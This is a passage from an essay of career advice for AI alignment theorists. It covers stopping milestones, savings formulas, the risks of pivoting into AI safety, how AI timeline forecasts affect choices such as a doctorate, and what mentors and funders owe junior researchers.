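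A co-author can improve the paper and later tell employers how the theorist works, but the theorist gives up some control over the research question. In 2019, Ngo argued that once people know enough effective altruists to reach the others through them, further contacts inside the movement add much less than contacts outside it. For a theorist who may need a job elsewhere, the ideal co-author is therefore an academic or engineer with a reputation outside alignment. The best time to ask for a reference is when the project ends, while the co-author still remembers the details.

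### A stopping date

Theorists rarely get a clear sign that they should stop, so it helps to decide in advance what would count as one. In *My current impressions on career choice for longtermists* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested four milestones for people trying out research on questions that matter to effective altruists:

- they are actually setting aside time for the research and producing written work;
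- they believe they have made several new and correct points of some importance;
- at least several people whose judgement they respect, and who have thought seriously about the subject, agree;
- they are making connections that seem likely to lead to funding or a job.

Karnofsky's "very rough impression/guess" was that someone who is an excellent fit should mostly reach the milestones within a year of full-time work, or within two to three years at one day a week. He counts from when a person first sets aside time intending to do the work, even if they then struggle to write anything. He expects many people to find the first milestone the hardest.

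The estimate is for excellent fits, so someone who hasn't reached the milestones after a year might still become a good researcher. John Wentworth guesses that most newcomers need about five years to do something plausibly useful, which doesn't necessarily conflict with the estimate. Karnofsky told a reader that a year should be enough to see signs of promise, but that people could take much longer to reach their potential.

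A more serious gap for a career is that a theorist could meet all four milestones through forum posts and conversations with other theorists and still have nothing to show a stranger. The written criteria should therefore include some portable capital and minimum savings. For example, a theorist might decide to stop on 1 December 2027 unless they have a paper under review, a co-author who has agreed to give them a reference, and enough money to pay for an exit.

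Theorists also need fallback options. Benjamin Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, recommends on the SuperDataScience podcast having a plan A, some nearby alternatives as plan B, and a plan Z in case everything goes wrong. For a theorist, plan A might be another grant and plan B a job in interpretability. Plan Z could be tutoring mathematics while living with family, and someone who can't name a tolerable plan Z isn't ready to live on six-month grants.

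### How much money to keep

The amount of savings a theorist needs depends on how long it would take to find another job:

savings needed = (months of job search + months of retraining) × monthly costs

The invented theorist from the section on grants spends $3,000 a month. If retraining takes three months and the job search takes five, the theorist needs (3 + 5) × $3,000 = $24,000 to cover both. The search could take that long because a single employer can take two months or more to decide, and the first application often fails.

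After two grants with a three-month gap between them, this theorist has only $13,500, enough for four and a half months. To cover eight months, they would have to start retraining only ten or eleven weeks into the second grant, three and a half months before it ends. Without the gap, they would have $22,500 after two grants and could reach $24,000 about a month into a third. A theorist who can already program well enough to be hired could skip retraining and would need only $15,000.

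The formula works best for deciding when to leave. When savings plus unspent grant money fall to the amount needed, the theorist should start the exit, even if the research seems close to a breakthrough. They should also ask the funder whether they may spend the last part of a grant on retraining, because most funders will have given the money for research.

### Why advice that helps the field can hurt the person who takes it

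Much of the advice that theorists hear comes from people who want the field to have more good researchers. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone*, a draft posted on the EA Forum, uses a simple model to show how such advice can be sincere and still mislead. Its example is Alice, a senior software engineer in her mid-thirties who takes six months off to apply for AI safety jobs. The value of her attempt is

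value = (λ × p × S / r − c) × T

Here λ is the number of suitable openings a year, p is her chance of an offer from each, and S is how much better the new job would be for her each year, including the good she expects to do. The discount rate r reduces the value of later years, c is her loss from a year without work, and T is the expected length of her search in years, also discounted. The attempt is worthwhile if the part in brackets is positive, which requires p to be greater than r × c / (λ × S).

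A failed six months costs Alice $25,000, so c is $50,000 a year. Suppose there are 24 openings a year and r is one third, roughly what she might use if she expected the job to matter for about three years. Suppose also that the job pays the same as her old one and that she values the good it would do at $50,000 a year. She then breaks even if each opening gives her a 1.4% chance of an offer. At 2%, T is 0.41 and the attempt is worth about $9,000 to her, so trying can be rational even though she has only about a 21% chance of getting any offer in six months.

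If Alice gets the job, the field gains only the difference in value between her work and the runner-up's, because the runner-up would otherwise have done the job. While she searches, the field loses the $18,000 a year that she normally donates. By the same formula, the field loses about $1,500 if she would do $10,000 a year more good than the runner-up, and gains about $10,000 if she would do $30,000 a year more. Alice can't tell which case she is in, because nobody has measured how much applicants differ.

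In the draft's model, the value of encouraging more people to apply depends heavily on that spread. If a few applicants are many times better than the rest, the field benefits from persuading many people to try, even though most will fail. If applicants are fairly similar, more encouragement mostly adds failures. In either case, the organisations that encourage people don't bear the consequences of those failures, and they may be tempted to judge themselves by how many people apply.

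The draft also makes the stronger claim that far too many people will apply even if they correctly account for what the runner-up would have achieved. In one case, the ideal number of applicants is about 30,000, but more than 400,000 have a reason to apply. But this result depends on comparing Alice's cost for a single application with the donations she gives up in a year. When both are measured over the same six months, the search costs Alice $25,000 and the field $9,000. On those figures, someone who counted only their true contribution would stop searching too early for the field's good, though too many people would apply if they credited themselves with everything the job achieves.

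Alice is also much better protected than most theorists. The model assumes that she can return to her old job and that losing her last $1,000 is no worse than losing any other $1,000. A theorist who could earn little elsewhere has a lower c, so by the formula, the gamble is worth taking at even worse odds, although they may have no job to return to.

The draft advises people not to leave a job if a major funder refuses to pay for the transition. This advice is sensible for theorists, but a refusal is less informative in their case because it may only mean that the few evaluators prefer experiments.

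### The case for taking the risk

Few people can set a research agenda, and employers expect to need more of them as AI takes over running experiments. Someone who might become one of them could lose a lot by spending their most inventive years on work chosen to improve their CV. Karnofsky expects some conceptual researchers to have their best insights relatively early.

Pursuing credentials can also divert people from the problem they set out to solve. Byrnes went into physics, and chose a graduate school, to invent better solar cells. Two papers from the first two labs he joined have about 1,400 and 500 citations, but neither project had any chance of making solar cells cheaper or better. He had more practical success with some simulation code that he tidied up and released in his spare time, which people at at least two solar cell companies have used. Byrnes sees the same danger for students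 who look for alignment projects in universities, because each project also has to please reviewers and a dissertation committee.

Byrnes's story is a better argument for keeping some time free than for skipping a doctorate. He learned physics in a doctoral programme, then supported himself with a job while pursuing AI safety as a hobby. Theorists on grants also have to please their funders.

### How forecasts change the choice

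If AI systems will soon do most research, career capital that takes ten years to become useful is worth little. Several well-known forecast timelines became much shorter in the autumn of 2026. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

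Researchers disagree about how fast AI will advance. Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) brought together Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence in 2027, and Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months, but also devotes a section to the many sceptics.

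The table compares a year of retraining that starts in January 2027 with a doctorate that runs from autumn 2027 to early 2033. It shows how many years a person could use each before AI replaces human researchers. The slow forecast assigns a 20% chance to replacement in 2030, 30% to 2035 and 50% to 2045, which is roughly consistent with Erdil's figures. The fast forecast, for someone who mostly agrees with Patel, assigns 80% to 2030 and 10% to each of the other years.

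| Preparation | AI takes over in 2030 | In 2035 | In 2045 | Average, slow forecast | Average, fast forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year of retraining | 2 years | 7 years | 17 years | 11 years | 4 years |
| Doctorate | 0 years | 2 years | 12 years | 6.6 years | 1.4 years |

On the fast forecast, a doctorate takes five and a half years and is then useful for an average of 1.4 years, so it is a poor choice for anyone who doesn't value the stipend or the research along the way. On the slow forecast it is reasonable, particularly if it leads to jobs that a year of retraining would not. Retraining is worth the time on either forecast, but if AI takes over in 2030, this is true only if the person finds a job quickly.

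Expecting rapid AI progress is a weaker reason to stay in theory than it first appears. A theorist who expects AI to take over research by 2030 needs a reason to think their own results will matter before then. The case for staying is stronger if their work might help within two years than if it needs twenty.

One of the two possible mistakes also does more harm than the other. If AI automates research in 2030, a theorist who kept $24,000 in reserve and wrote one paper a year will have lost a few months of theory work. If it doesn't, a theorist who spent everything because 2030 seemed certain will start 2031 with no savings and a longer gap to explain. Patel's forecast moved by years within a few months, less time than many grants last, so theorists should be wary of giving up a degree or their last savings because of this autumn's forecast.

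On any of these forecasts, a year of full-time theory is a reasonable risk for someone who has already done promising work part-time, has the savings the formula requires and can name a tolerable plan Z. It is a much worse risk for someone with no degree, savings or outside referee, and six months in an ordinary job would probably improve their position more than another grant. Exceptional talent could change that, but they are badly placed to judge whether they have it.

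### What mentors and funders owe

If a mentor persuades a student to work on the hardest problems, the mentor may get a collaborator and a funder may get a breakthrough, but the student is hurt most if the work fails. Mentors and funders therefore owe students more than encouragement, starting with an honest estimate of their chances. Ngo remembers expecting to get into AI safety easily, an impression that came mostly from other students. Because so much advice in the community is informal, a warning in an official guide may not be enough, and mentors should tell students the odds in person.

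Some programmes already publish part of the information applicants need. *Should I apply to a 3.5% acceptance rate fellowship?*, written by the organisers, gives the acceptance rate and a simple formula for deciding whether to apply, and estimates that most applications take two to four hours. It also raises the concern that the low rate will put off very promising people, which is a fair objection to quoting a single figure for everyone. MATS's records show how many applicants reached each stage. Neither source covers what happens to people several years later, so a mentor can honestly say only that nobody knows those odds, and describe what became of their own former students, including those who left.

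Funders also owe grantees notice before the money stops. With a twelve-month grant, a funder could decide on renewal after nine months, so a rejected theorist would have three months to look for work instead of learning of the rejection after the money had run out. The funder would have less research to judge, and deciding early is harder with six-month grants. No funder of individual theorists seems to promise such notice.

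Grants for leaving AI safety also seem to be missing. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone* mentions that Open Philanthropy has offered career transition grants, but these help people move into the field. A theorist retraining for experimental safety work might qualify for one, but someone leaving for a bank presumably would not.

An exit grant doesn't have to cost much. The hypothetical theorist needs $9,000 to cover three months of living costs, or $12,000 before tax at 25%. If a funder made 40 six-month grants of $35,000 and ten of the recipients then left, exit grants for all ten would cost $120,000, less than 9% of the $1.4 million spent on the original grants. Theorists who can afford to leave have less reason to keep applying for grants to do work they no longer believe in, though some donors would rather spend the money on research.

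References are the easiest help to give, and some MATS mentors already provide them. A useful reference describes what the mentor saw the person do, in terms an employer outside alignment can understand. The mentor should also tell the junior privately about any serious doubts, earlier than Thomas Kwa heard such doubts at MIRI.

Adults who know the odds can choose a risky career for themselves, and a small funder can't insure everyone it supports. People who recruit others into the field have the greatest obligation to them. A mentor who persuades a 19-year-old to leave university for agent foundations owes that student much more than a funder owes an experienced programmer who applied unprompted, and should at least make sure the student takes a leave of absence rather than withdrawing.
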